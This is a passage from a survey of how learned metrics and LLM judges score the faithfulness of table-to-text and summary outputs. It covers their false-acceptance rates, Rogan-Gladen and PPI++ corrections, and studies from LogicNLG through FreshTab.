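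The other explanation is that text generators trained on LogicNLG learn to imitate the kind of sentence that Table-BERT learned to accept, because Chen and colleagues built LogicNLG from TabFact's true statements. When such a generator makes a mistake, the result may look like a true TabFact statement in every respect except its logic.

Table-BERT may pass a generator's false statements more because of the kind of errors they contain than because of their style. Style alone can't be the reason, because TabFact's false statements have the same style as its true ones. But TabFact's crowdworkers put in wrong details deliberately, while a generator produces words that its training makes probable for that table. The generator's mistakes are therefore ones that a language model is likely to rate as plausible, and Table-BERT is also a language model.

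Some results fit this idea. In the test on altered sentences, Table-BERT and the best generator had almost the same success rate. The two measures differ slightly, but the classifier doesn't seem to have picked up much more information from the tables than the generator did. The false-acceptance rate also seems to depend on where the false sentences come from. Nan and colleagues measured a rate of about 36% for NLI-Acc in their reliability test, about half the rate estimated for the *PLOG* systems.

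This explanation is still a conjecture. A direct test would train the same classifier on false sentences that generators wrote and check whether it then accepted fewer of them.

Models that were not trained on TabFact also lean toward accepting. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and more than 75% of the invalid feedback. These rates are almost the same as the estimates for NLI-Acc, though the judges, task and training data were different. The cause may therefore be more general than the design of TabFact.

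### Moving the cut-off

The simplest remedy is to require an entailment probability above some threshold higher than 0.5. This lowers b, but it also lowers a. A higher threshold can't help with false sentences that get very high probabilities, such as the one about Malcolm Fraser's home, which all five of Falke and colleagues' classifiers rated at 0.96 or more.

Changing the cut-off also moves the break-even point. With labeled examples, a researcher can choose a cut-off that gives the right score for one system, but the same cut-off will usually give a worse system too high a score and a better one too low a score.

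One of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study shows how a stricter metric can give a less accurate score. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 46.5% of the invalid feedback, but also only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Suppose 93% of a system's feedback is valid, which is typical of the systems that people checked in this study. The score formula gives:

| Judge | a | b | Score when 93% is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
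| Typical judge | 0.96 | 0.75 | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.465 | 81.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro catches more than twice as much of the invalid feedback as the typical judge, but its score is about 12 points too low. The typical judge misses most of the errors, but its score is only 1.5 points too high because there are few errors. For a system with 50% valid feedback, the typical judge's score would be about 35 points too high and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 15 points too high.

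Combining judges also introduces a cut-off, the number of votes needed to reject an item. When a majority of the 14 judges decided, the group caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, it caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in a system's score fell from 4.8 to 2.8 points. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes worked best.

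### Working back to the true share

Another remedy is to leave the metric alone and correct its score. Solving the score formula for f gives:

```
f = (s − b) / (a − b)
```

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, estimating a and b from human-labeled examples.

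For example, suppose people label 200 generated sentences and find 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful. A metric accepts 96 of the faithful sentences and 30 of the unfaithful ones, so a = 0.96 and b = 0.30. If a new system then scores 69.6%, its true share is:

```
f = (0.696 − 0.30) / (0.96 − 0.30) = 0.396 / 0.66 = 0.60
```

The metric over-credited this system by 9.6 points.

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires only that a and b stay the same, so the new system can have a different share of faithful sentences from the labeled sample. Subtracting the average over-credit would require the same share, because over-credit shrinks as f rises.

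The correction becomes less reliable as a and b get closer, because dividing by a − b magnifies any error in s, a or b. A 2-point error in s changes the corrected share by about 3 points if a − b is 0.66, but by about 9 points if it is 0.22. When a and b are equal, s provides no information about f, and the formula divides by zero.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

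```
[ s(1 − s)/n  +  (1 − f)² × b(1 − b)/m0  +  f² × a(1 − a)/m1 ]  /  (a − b)²
```

Here n is the number of sentences the metric scores, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of unfaithful and faithful sentences that people label. The table below applies this to a system that is faithful in 60% of its sentences, using the rates estimated for the *PLOG* systems. It assumes the metric scores all 4,305 sentences in the LogicNLG test set (n = 4,305) and people label 100 sentences of each kind (m0 = m1 = 100).

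| Method | a − b | Uncorrected score | Corrected share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX-Acc | 0.66 | 69.6% | 60% | 7 points |
| NLI-Acc | 0.22 | 87.2% | 60% | 19 points |
| SP-Acc | 0.13 | 50.8% | 60% | 55 points |
| People judge 200 of the system's sentences | – | – | 60% | 7 points |

The correction works for TAPEX-Acc and helps somewhat with NLI-Acc, whose uncorrected score is 27 points too high. It makes the SP-Acc estimate worse, because the uncorrected score is only 9 points off and the corrected score could take almost any value.

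Even with TAPEX-Acc, the corrected estimate is no more precise than one from having people judge 200 of the system's sentences directly. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Even after correction, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

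### When the rates change

The correction would save more work if researchers could measure the rates a and b once and reuse them for every new system. This is safe only if the rates stay the same across systems.

In the *PLOG* results, additional training raised T5-base's NLI-Acc by 5 points, although people judged about 40% of its sentences correct both before and after. Correcting NLI-Acc with the rates estimated above puts the share of correct sentences at about 28% before the training and 51% after. The correction therefore turns a false gain of 5 points into one of 23, even though these two systems were among the six used to estimate the rates. It can also return impossible values, such as a share of about −78% for the 2020 system with an NLI-Acc of 56.8%.

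Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with LLM judges. In one test, two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large, the judge, was much better at recognizing Qwen's errors. For its judgments of Qwen's answers, a − b was 0.38, while for Gemma's it was only 0.09. These are the estimates of how many points more accurate Gemma was:

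| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 |

The uncorrected judge scored the wrong model higher, and correcting with shared rates more than doubled the error. The margin of error after that correction did not include zero, so the wrong answer would have looked reliable. Correcting with separate rates removed most of the bias, but the result could have been anywhere from −64 to +53.

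Having too few labels can cause a similar problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates for a set of movie recommendations came from only three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero.

The correction works much better when the judge is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it recognized 87% of the similar ones and wrongly accepted 3% of the others, so a − b was 0.84. With these rates, the correction would reduce a raw share of 10% to about 8%. It still assumes that the rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, which were not in the labeled sample. According to the study, this assumption is plausible but untested.

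PPI++, the last method in Fiedler's comparison, copes better with a poor judge. It starts from human labels for some of a system's own outputs and adjusts their average with the judge's scores:

```
f = human average on the labeled outputs
    + λ × (judge's score on all outputs − judge's score on the labeled outputs)
```

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. As a − b approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the two methods and, according to Fiedler, finds PPI++ more precise. The drawback of PPI++ is that people have to label outputs from every new system. In the biology test, PPI++ picked the right model but still overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points.

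## 2023: language models write the sentences and judge them

Until 2023, LogicNLG sentences came from fairly small models trained on the benchmark's own examples, and NLI-Acc scored most of these models too high. Then researchers gave the task to large language models such as GPT-4, which needed few or no examples. People found GPT-4's sentences more faithful, but NLI-Acc and SP-Acc scored some of them far too low. Researchers also prompted language models to judge the sentences, and the resulting scores tracked human judgments about as closely as TAPEX-Acc did.

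### LoFT: true programs, imperfect sentences

LoFT, which Zhao and colleagues released in February 2023, starts from logical forms that are already true:

1. A program fills in one of 45 templates with columns and values from the table. For each table and choice of columns, it produces 20 logical forms that return true.
2. A language model, BART, turns each logical form into a sentence.
3. A classifier compares each sentence with the table and removes the ones it rejects.
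4. LoFT picks five of the remaining sentences at random.

One table lists five top earners on a golf tour. LoFT wrote that the average earnings of Hale Irwin and Dana Quigley were 19,663,467, which is correct. An earlier system, R2D2, wrote that Bruce Fleisher had the highest earnings, although Fleisher came fourth.

An execution-based check of LoFT's logical forms would have given it a score of 100%, but people judged only 75.0% of its sentences faithful, even after the filter. SP-Acc, which has to translate the finished sentence back into a program, accepted 57.7%.

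The training data may explain some of the errors. LogicNLG doesn't include logical forms, so the LoFT team used a semantic parser to produce them for 15,637 training sentences. They acknowledge that some of the forms may not match the sentences, in which case BART was trained partly on mismatched pairs.

But a language model can also misstate a logical form that people wrote and checked. Alonso and Agirre (2023), in *Automatic Logical Forms improve fidelity in Table-to-Text generation*, gave GPT-2 tables from *Logic2Text* with different amounts of help. Eighteen volunteer researchers judged sentences about 90 tables:

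| What GPT-2 received with the table | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Nothing (result from *Logic2Text*) | 20.2% |
| The values to mention | 44.9% |
| An automatic logical form | 75.0% |
| A hand-made logical form | 82.4% |

The system that wrote the automatic logical forms ran its candidates on the table and discarded any that returned false. This execution-based check couldn't catch mistakes that GPT-2 made afterwards.

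Alonso and Agirre examined the errors GPT-2 still made with hand-made logical forms. In 40% of them, it got a comparison wrong, for example by writing "smaller" for "larger" or leaving out "most" or "roughly". In another 33%, it omitted part of the logical form. The remaining 27% were wording or spelling mistakes, such as "foulisco" for "francisco".

A small omission can make a sentence false. In one example, a correct logical form calculates the average attendance at the Philadelphia Eagles' winning games as 52,500. A sentence that left out "winning" would be false, because the average for all five games in the table is 49,940.

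A sentence can also be true without expressing the logical form it was generated from. In *Logic2Text*, Chen and colleagues found that the table supported 82.4% of GPT-2's sentences, but only 73.0% matched the meaning of the logical form. Different people judged different samples for these two figures, so the gap is approximate.

### A filter that may share the metric's errors

LoFT's filter was trained on TabFact, as were the models behind NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc. How much this inflates the two scores depends on how often the filter and each metric accept the same false sentences.

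Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, of which 60 are faithful. The filter accepts 95% of the faithful sentences and 50% of the unfaithful ones, leaving 57 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The metric has the same two acceptance rates:

| | Faithful | Metric's score | Over-credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 77% | 17 points |
| Filter, with errors unrelated to the metric's | 74% | 83% | 9 points |
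| Filter, with exactly the same errors as the metric | 74% | 100% | 26 points |

The filter improves the text equally whether its errors are unrelated to the metric's or the same. Over-credit falls if the errors are unrelated, because fewer false sentences remain. If they are the same, the metric accepts every false sentence that remains.

LoFT's results do not clearly show inflation. These are the differences between R2D2's scores and LoFT's:

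| Measure | R2D2 | LoFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 50.8 | 57.7 | +6.9 |
| NLI-Acc | 85.6 | 86.9 | +1.3 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 60.2 | 61.8 | +1.6 |
| Judged faithful by people | 71.5 | 75.0 | +3.5 |

If the filter had greatly inflated NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, they should have risen more than the human figure, but they rose less. This is weak evidence, because the two systems differ in other ways and people judged only 250 sentences from each. A better test would compare LoFT's output with and without the filter.

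SP-Acc rose the most, perhaps because its parser searches for the same kinds of programs that LoFT starts from. But SP-Acc was still 17 points below the human figure.

### GPT-4 writes the sentences

In *Large Language Models are Effective Table-to-Text Generators, Evaluators, and Feedback Providers* (May 2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 LogicNLG tables, with five sentences per table. They later added other models and published the study at the EMNLP conference as *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*. The models date from early 2023 and are now several generations old.

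The language models received either no examples or one or two example tables with sentences. In some tests, the examples also showed the reasoning behind each sentence. In one example, based on a table of Australian football matches, the reasoning identifies 93 points as the highest score in the two score columns and Footscray as the team that scored it. The example then states that Footscray scored the most points.

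In the first draft, people judged 89% to 92% of GPT-4's sentences faithful, depending on the prompt. The older systems scored 81% (LoFT), 77% (PLOG) and 72% (R2D2).

### LLM judges that explain their verdicts

The same team also used language models as judges. They took the method from Chen (2022), in *Large Language Models are few(1)-shot Table Reasoners*, which showed that a language model could check statements about tables after seeing one or two examples. One example in the prompt contains this part of a cycling table:

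| Cyclist | Points |
|---|---|
| Samuel Sánchez | 7 |
| Stéphane Goubert | 5 |
| Haimar Zubeldia | 3 |
| David Moncoutié | 1 |

In the prompt's example, the claim is that three cyclists scored fewer than 10 points. The explanation lists the cyclists who did, notes that there are four instead of three, and concludes that the claim is false. The prompt then gives a new table and claim, and the model writes its own explanation followed by a verdict. This method is called chain-of-thought prompting.

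CoT-3.5-Acc is the share of sentences that GPT-3.5 judges true with this method, and CoT-4-Acc is the share for GPT-4. Readers can check which rows the judge counted, which they can't do with TAPEX-Acc. But neither metric is execution-based, because the language model counts the rows itself and can make mistakes.

With one example, GPT-3's accuracy on TabFact rose from 72.0% to 75.5% when it explained its verdicts step by step, and to 77.3% when it wrote five explanations and a majority vote decided the verdict. TAPEX was more accurate, at 84.2%, but it had trained on TabFact's examples.

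Chen found that large tables caused the most errors. To keep the prompts short, Chen included only the first 22 rows and eight columns of each table. If a table lists 30 games, a judge that sees only 22 of them can't reliably check how many the team won. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing.

### How closely the metrics followed people

Zhao and colleagues compared the metrics by system-level correlation. They averaged each metric's scores for each system and calculated how closely these averages followed the average human scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The TabFact accuracies below come from the first draft, which did not include CoT-4-Acc.

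| Metric | Accuracy on TabFact | Correlation with people, first draft | Correlation with people, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 63.5% | 0.495 | 0.458 |
| NLI-Acc | 65.1% | 0.533 | 0.526 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 81.0% | 0.761 | 0.705 |
| CoT-3.5-Acc | 78.0% | 0.813 | 0.787 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 84.2% | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| CoT-4-Acc | – | – | 0.816 |

The three best metrics in the published version are almost tied. Zhao and colleagues left out GPT-4's sentences so that GPT-4 did not judge its own writing, which left only eight systems. With so few, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.23 to 0.96 for TAPEX-Acc and −0.28 to 0.90 for NLI-Acc. We can't tell from these results whether TAPEX-Acc or CoT-4-Acc is better.

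Such uncertainty is common. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric, on a standard set of summaries. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a metric can match one set of human ratings by luck and do worse when researchers repeat the experiment.

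One unusually good or bad system can also raise a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) showed this by repeatedly drawing ten machine translation systems from a set of 22. Whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier, every metric had a correlation above 0.97.

The outlier in the LogicNLG comparison was GPT2-C2F, the coarse-to-fine system from 2020, with 54% of its sentences judged faithful. Recalculated from the published averages for the eight systems, the correlation for TAPEX-Acc is about 0.71, and it falls to 0.07 without GPT2-C2F. TAPEX-Acc therefore separated one weak system from the rest, but there is almost no evidence in these data that it could rank the others.

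The same recalculation gives an NLI-Acc near 0 instead of the published 0.526, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In 2025, *FreshTab* collected human judgments, TAPEX scores and LLM judgments for sentences about newer tables.

### Too high for one writer, too low for another

The errors in individual scores are easier to see than differences between correlations. These results are from the published version, in percent:

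| System | Metric | Score | Judged faithful by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-C2F | NLI-Acc | 71.4 | 54 | +17.4 |
| LLaMA2, two examples | NLI-Acc | 52.4 | 79 | −26.6 |
| GPT-4, two examples with reasoning | NLI-Acc | 76.8 | 92 | −15.2 |
| GPT-4, no examples | SP-Acc | 43.2 | 90 | −46.8 |

LLaMA2 scored 19 points lower than GPT2-C2F on NLI-Acc but 25 points higher in human evaluation. A researcher who relied on NLI-Acc would have chosen the much less faithful system.

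A high share of faithful sentences isn't enough to explain these low scores. At the acceptance rates estimated from *PLOG*, NLI-Acc should over-credit any system that is less than 95% faithful, so the classifier's acceptance rates must have been different for LLaMA2's sentences. It accepted at most 52.4 of the 79 faithful sentences in every 100, and that many only if every sentence it accepted was faithful. It therefore rejected at least a third of the faithful sentences, compared with an estimated 4% for the *PLOG* systems.

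By the same calculation, NLI-Acc rejected at least 16% of GPT-4's faithful sentences when the prompt included reasoning. SP-Acc rejected at least 52% of them when the prompt had no examples.

Changing the prompt could also change a score without much change in faithfulness. The first draft gives these results for GPT-4, which differ slightly from the published ones:

| Prompt | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | People |
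|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 38.8 | 86.8 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 90 |
| Two examples | 58.8 | 81.4 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 89 |
| Two examples with reasoning | 60.0 | 74.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92 |

From the first row to the last, SP-Acc rose by 21 points and NLI-Acc fell by 13, while the human figure changed by only 2. The examples came from LogicNLG, so they may have led GPT-4 to write the kind of short sentences that SP-Acc's parser handles best.

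NLI-Acc may have fallen because the reasoning examples encouraged GPT-4 to make more complicated claims, which the metric's classifier is poor at checking. Unfamiliar style doesn't explain the fall, since the examples should have made GPT-4's sentences more like the ones the classifier was trained on. Zhao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

TAPEX-Acc was within 4 points of the human figures for GPT-4 but 7 to 20 points too low for the four older systems, so it exaggerated GPT-4's advantage. When the prompt included reasoning, GPT-4 scored about 30 points higher than LoFT on TAPEX-Acc but 11 points higher in the human evaluation.

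Newer LLM judges can also depend on which system wrote the text. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) had two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, check descriptions of database facts. The researchers also labeled some outputs by hand:

| Writer | Unfaithful according to people | Accepted by DeepSeek | Accepted by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, trained for the task | 14 | 3 | 3 |
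| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Both judges caught most of T5-Large's errors but almost none of Nemotron's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a judge's false-acceptance rate may be much higher on a stronger model's sentences than on a weaker model's.

### Did TAPAS and TAPEX learn TabFact too well?

Zhao and colleagues based their suspicion that TAPAS and TAPEX had overfitted to TabFact's rewritten statements on the correlations above. These are weak evidence because they come from so few systems. A test on different tables provides more information. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SCITAB*, collected 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers. These are the scores for telling supported claims from refuted ones, where guessing would score about 50:

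| Checker | Score |
|---|---|
| TAPAS, trained on TabFact | 50.3 |
| TAPEX, trained on TabFact | 56.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, a small language model | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 |
| A trained person, on 40 claims | 92.4 |

TAPAS and TAPEX lost almost all the accuracy they had on TabFact. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because scientific tables often have row headings, which most Wikipedia tables lack, and because the claims are longer.

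This supports the general idea of overfitting, but not the explanation about rewritten statements. A language model made *SCITAB*'s false claims by changing true ones as little as possible, much as TabFact's workers had. Several models that had not been trained on TabFact also did little better than guessing, so the claims were hard for most models of the time.

GPT-4 had a different weakness. When Lu and colleagues added claims that the table could neither confirm nor refute, its score fell to 64.8. It often labeled these claims as supported or refuted. This is a serious fault in a faithfulness metric, which should reject such claims.

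Lu and colleagues also tried an execution-based check, which ran Python code written by a language model. It scored 63.8, while InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, scored 68.1 by answering directly. In a sample of 50 errors, half came from code that used the wrong table cells and 22% came from ambiguous claims, such as one result being "significantly better" than another. As with SP-Acc, translating the claim into code caused more problems than running the code.

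### Ranking systems and measuring faithfulness

A metric can correlate perfectly with human judgments and still give inaccurate scores. Suppose people judge 60%, 70% and 80% of three systems' sentences faithful, and a metric scores the systems at 20%, 25% and 30%. The correlation is 1, but the metric understates faithfulness by 40 to 50 points. In the LoFT study, TAPEX-Acc ranked the three systems in the same order as people did but scored all of them too low.

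A metric may rank similar systems well and still fail when a different kind of system is added. People ranked four trained systems in the order GPT2-C2F, R2D2, PLOG and LoFT. NLI-Acc put five of the six pairs in the same order as people did, and its correlation with the human averages was 0.95. When LLaMA2 is added, NLI-Acc matches the human order on only six of ten pairs, and the correlation falls to 0.08.

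Zhao and colleagues also used TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc to test whether language models could correct other systems' sentences. They had three models edit the output of the four trained systems. GPT-4's edits raised both scores every time, and GPT2-C2F's TAPEX-Acc rose from 43.8 to 82.0.

In three of the 12 combinations of editor and system, however, TAPAS-Acc rose while TAPEX-Acc fell. When LLaMA2 edited PLOG's sentences, TAPAS-Acc rose by 11.2 points and TAPEX-Acc fell by 3.6. Without human judgments of the edited sentences, these scores can't show whether LLaMA2 made them more faithful.

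## 2025 and 2026: learned metrics meet new tables and longer documents

In 2023, TAPEX-Acc had a system-level correlation of 0.804 with human judgments. In October 2025, *FreshTab* found a correlation of 0.11 between the metric and new human judgments. A language model that judged the same kind of sentences reached 0.53. Other researchers tested learned metrics on long documents and on answers with planted errors. In 2026, one team found mistakes in the human labels used to rank metrics.

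### Tables newer than the models

Language models may have been trained on the Wikipedia tables in older benchmarks. To avoid this, *FreshTab* automatically builds a new benchmark every month from pages that are new or describe recent events. The version in the study used tables from February to May 2025, after the models' training data ended.

The study compared three sets of tables. The old set, LoTNLG, has 100 LogicNLG tables, mostly about sport. A new set of 100 tables has the same mix of subjects, and a diverse set of 200 new tables is divided evenly among sport, politics, culture and other subjects. Six open models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote five sentences about each table. One prompt assigned an operation to each sentence, such as a count or a comparison, and another let the model choose the operations.

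Crowd workers then checked the output of four models on 50 tables from each set. They highlighted errors and labelled each as incorrect, uncheckable, misleading or other. The last column of the table below gives the share of sentences they found neither incorrect nor misleading. All figures are percentages averaged over the same four models.

| Tables | TAPAS-Acc, operation assigned | TAPEX-Acc, operation assigned | TAPEX-Acc, free choice | People |
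|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 87.2 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 60.8 |
| New, same subjects | 77.7 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 69.8 |
| New, diverse | 76.7 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 66.5 |

TAPEX-Acc over-credited the models by about 23 points on the old tables and by 11 to 15 on the new ones. Counting uncheckable claims as errors would increase the over-crediting by as much as 7 points.

People found fewer errors on the new tables for all four models, but the average TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc scores fell. *FreshTab* attributes the drop in errors partly to the models making simpler claims about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D", than about the old ones, such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%".

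When the subjects stayed the same, the fall in TAPEX-Acc was not statistically significant for any model. The fall probably had little to do with the age of the tables. The operations assigned for the old tables came from human-written sentences, but those for the new tables were chosen at random. The published percentages imply that negative claims and claims about every row made up 37 of each model's 500 sentences on the old tables and 107 on the new ones. TAPEX-Acc accepts such claims less often. If the new set had the old mix of operations, the four models would average 84.0%, slightly more than on the old tables.

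On the diverse set, TAPEX-Acc fell significantly for four of the six models when the prompt assigned the operations. The same adjustment removes a little under half of the average fall. Empty outputs explain some of the rest, because TAPEX-Acc counts them as false, while TAPAS-Acc counts them as correct. DeepSeek, one of the four models whose outputs people checked, returned empty outputs 7% of the time for the diverse tables, compared with 1% for the old ones.

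### How 0.11 fits with 0.80

The two studies measured correlation over different units. The 2023 figure is a correlation across the averages of eight systems. *FreshTab* doesn't name its unit, but its appendix gives a separate correlation for each writer on one set of tables. Each writer has only one average on that set, so the unit must be smaller, probably a sentence or a table.

This matters because errors on individual sentences can cancel out in an average over hundreds of them. If the metric and the people each give every sentence a yes or a no, the correlation r depends on the quantities in the score formula:

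```
r = (a − b) × sqrt( f(1 − f) / (s(1 − s)) )
```

As before, a and b are the true- and false-acceptance rates, f is the share of faithful sentences and s is the metric's score. With the average figures from *FreshTab*, the formula gives these rough estimates:

| Metric | r | True sentences accepted | False sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX-Acc | 0.11 | 85% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.53 | 90% | 40% |

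TAPEX-Acc's estimated false-acceptance rate was only 30% for the *PLOG* systems of 2022. If the new estimate is right, the metric accepts about as many false sentences from these writers as NLI-Acc accepted in 2022. Careless crowd workers would lower both correlations, so they can't explain why the judge did so much better. But the judge's prompt closely followed the workers' instructions, which gave it an advantage.

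The unit is only part of the explanation. The published results also include averages for 12 combinations of writer and table set. Across these averages, TAPEX-Acc correlates with the human figures at about 0.33 when the models chose the operations and −0.16 when the prompt assigned them. With only 12 points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

The choice of text-generating models probably matters more. The 2023 correlation came mostly from one weak outlier, GPT2-C2F. *FreshTab* had no such outlier, since people found 57% to 65% of each model's sentences acceptable on the old tables. Neither study shows that TAPEX-Acc can rank competent models.

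The new tables can't be the main reason, because TAPEX-Acc over-credited the models most on the old ones. The human evaluation protocol affects how large the over-credit is. In 2023, people judged about 90% of GPT-4's sentences about LogicNLG tables faithful, whereas the crowd workers found errors in about 40% of the sentences that newer models wrote about similar tables. Asking people to highlight errors may make them stricter, though nobody has tested this on the same sentences.

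The judge's reliability also depended on which model wrote the sentences. On the old tables, Llama's verdicts had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.61 with human verdicts. Gemma 3's verdicts had a correlation of 0.82 for its own sentences but only 0.43 for DeepSeek's.

### Rewording summaries of long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on summaries of science-fiction stories, human rights judgments and groups of computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning, so a good metric's score should have hardly changed.

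Most of the metrics can't process such long sources at once, so a program found passages similar to each summary sentence and, like SummaC, averaged the best scores. MiniCheck, a classifier trained to check claims against documents, could process the whole source.

Paraphrasing the legal summaries lowered the score of AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38 and that of SummaC's trained version from 0.33 to 0.21. MiniCheck's score barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. On the other two kinds of text, paraphrasing had little effect on any metric.

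Adding an unrelated sentence from the source to a summary often raised its score. On the legal summaries, the score from SummaC's simple version rose from 0.38 to 0.48, which is about what averaging would produce. These summaries have about four sentences, and a copied sentence should score close to 1, which would raise the average to about 0.50. A system could therefore offset the low score of a false sentence by copying sentences from the source.

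Mujahid and colleagues did not set out to test false summaries, but one of their edits seems to have produced many. GPT-4o had to rewrite statements using negations without changing their meaning. In the printed example, a problem that "remains unsolved" became one that "remains solved". A separate entailment classifier found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in these summaries contradicted the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for the other edits. These are the average scores before and after the negation edit:

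| Metric | Legal | Scientific | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.73 → 0.32 | 0.68 → 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |

Mujahid and colleagues treat the large drops for MiniCheck and UniEval as a weakness. They argue that a negated sentence can look contradictory on its own even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But if many of the edited sentences are false, as the example suggests, the lower scores were justified. AlignScore and SummaC gave the altered scientific and fiction summaries about the same scores as the originals. Only a manual check could show how many of the edited sentences were false.

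The original summaries also scored low. People wrote them, so most are presumably faithful, yet AlignScore averaged only 0.18 on the fiction summaries. On long documents, some metrics therefore score faithful text too low, the opposite of NLI-Acc's error, perhaps because the evidence for one sentence is spread over many passages. Including more of the text around each passage raised AlignScore's average on the legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64.

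### Answers with more and more errors

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested metrics on deliberately false text. They took 100 questions and reference answers from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, then altered it in four steps, changing more facts at each step. For example, one answer correctly dates the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. The date becomes August 5, 1776 in the first altered version and August 5, 1781 in the second, and in the last version the colonies are breaking away from Spanish rule.

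The metrics compared each version with the reference answer, which is easier than checking it against a long source. Six language models rated each version from 1 to 5. Two other methods split the answer into short claims and checked each one. The first, from the RAGAS toolkit, used GPT-4o-mini for both steps. The second used an open model to split the answer and an ordinary entailment classifier to check the claims.

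A perfect metric would have a correlation of −1 with the number of steps. The judges reached −0.62 to −0.74, the version with the entailment classifier −0.82 or −0.83, and RAGAS −0.87. The test may favor the methods that count claims, because each step changed a similar number of facts. But they also did better on a measure based only on the order of the answers.

False answers could still pass. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, roughly the share of facts left unchanged in the last version. If the fall was even, the first two altered versions scored about 0.8 and 0.6, so both would pass a cut-off of 0.5. Prometheus 2, a model trained as a judge, sometimes failed to lower its score for errors and sometimes penalized correct answers. Gharsallah and colleagues do not report how many false answers each method would accept at a fixed cut-off.

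### An entailment score for diffusion models

Researchers still use entailment scores for text about tables. In October 2026, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf used one to study diffusion language models in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. This could in principle help with sentences in which an early number depends on a later name.

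The models described highlighted cells from ToTTo, a simpler task than LogicNLG. An entailment classifier read the cells and each description, and the score was its average entailment probability. The team also checked 30 descriptions from each of four models by hand. These are the results when the prompt contained three examples:

| Writer | Average entailment probability | Faithful in the manual check |
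|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.31 | 0% |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 0.62 | 47% |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned on ToTTo | 0.53 | 27% |

The entailment score put the diffusion models in the right order and well ahead of the older models, but it overestimated the share of faithful descriptions by 15 to 31 points. These figures are imprecise because an average probability is not quite the same as an acceptance rate, there were only 30 descriptions, and the reported error categories don't add up to 100%. Even so, GPT-2's score of 0.30 is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of its 30 descriptions was faithful.

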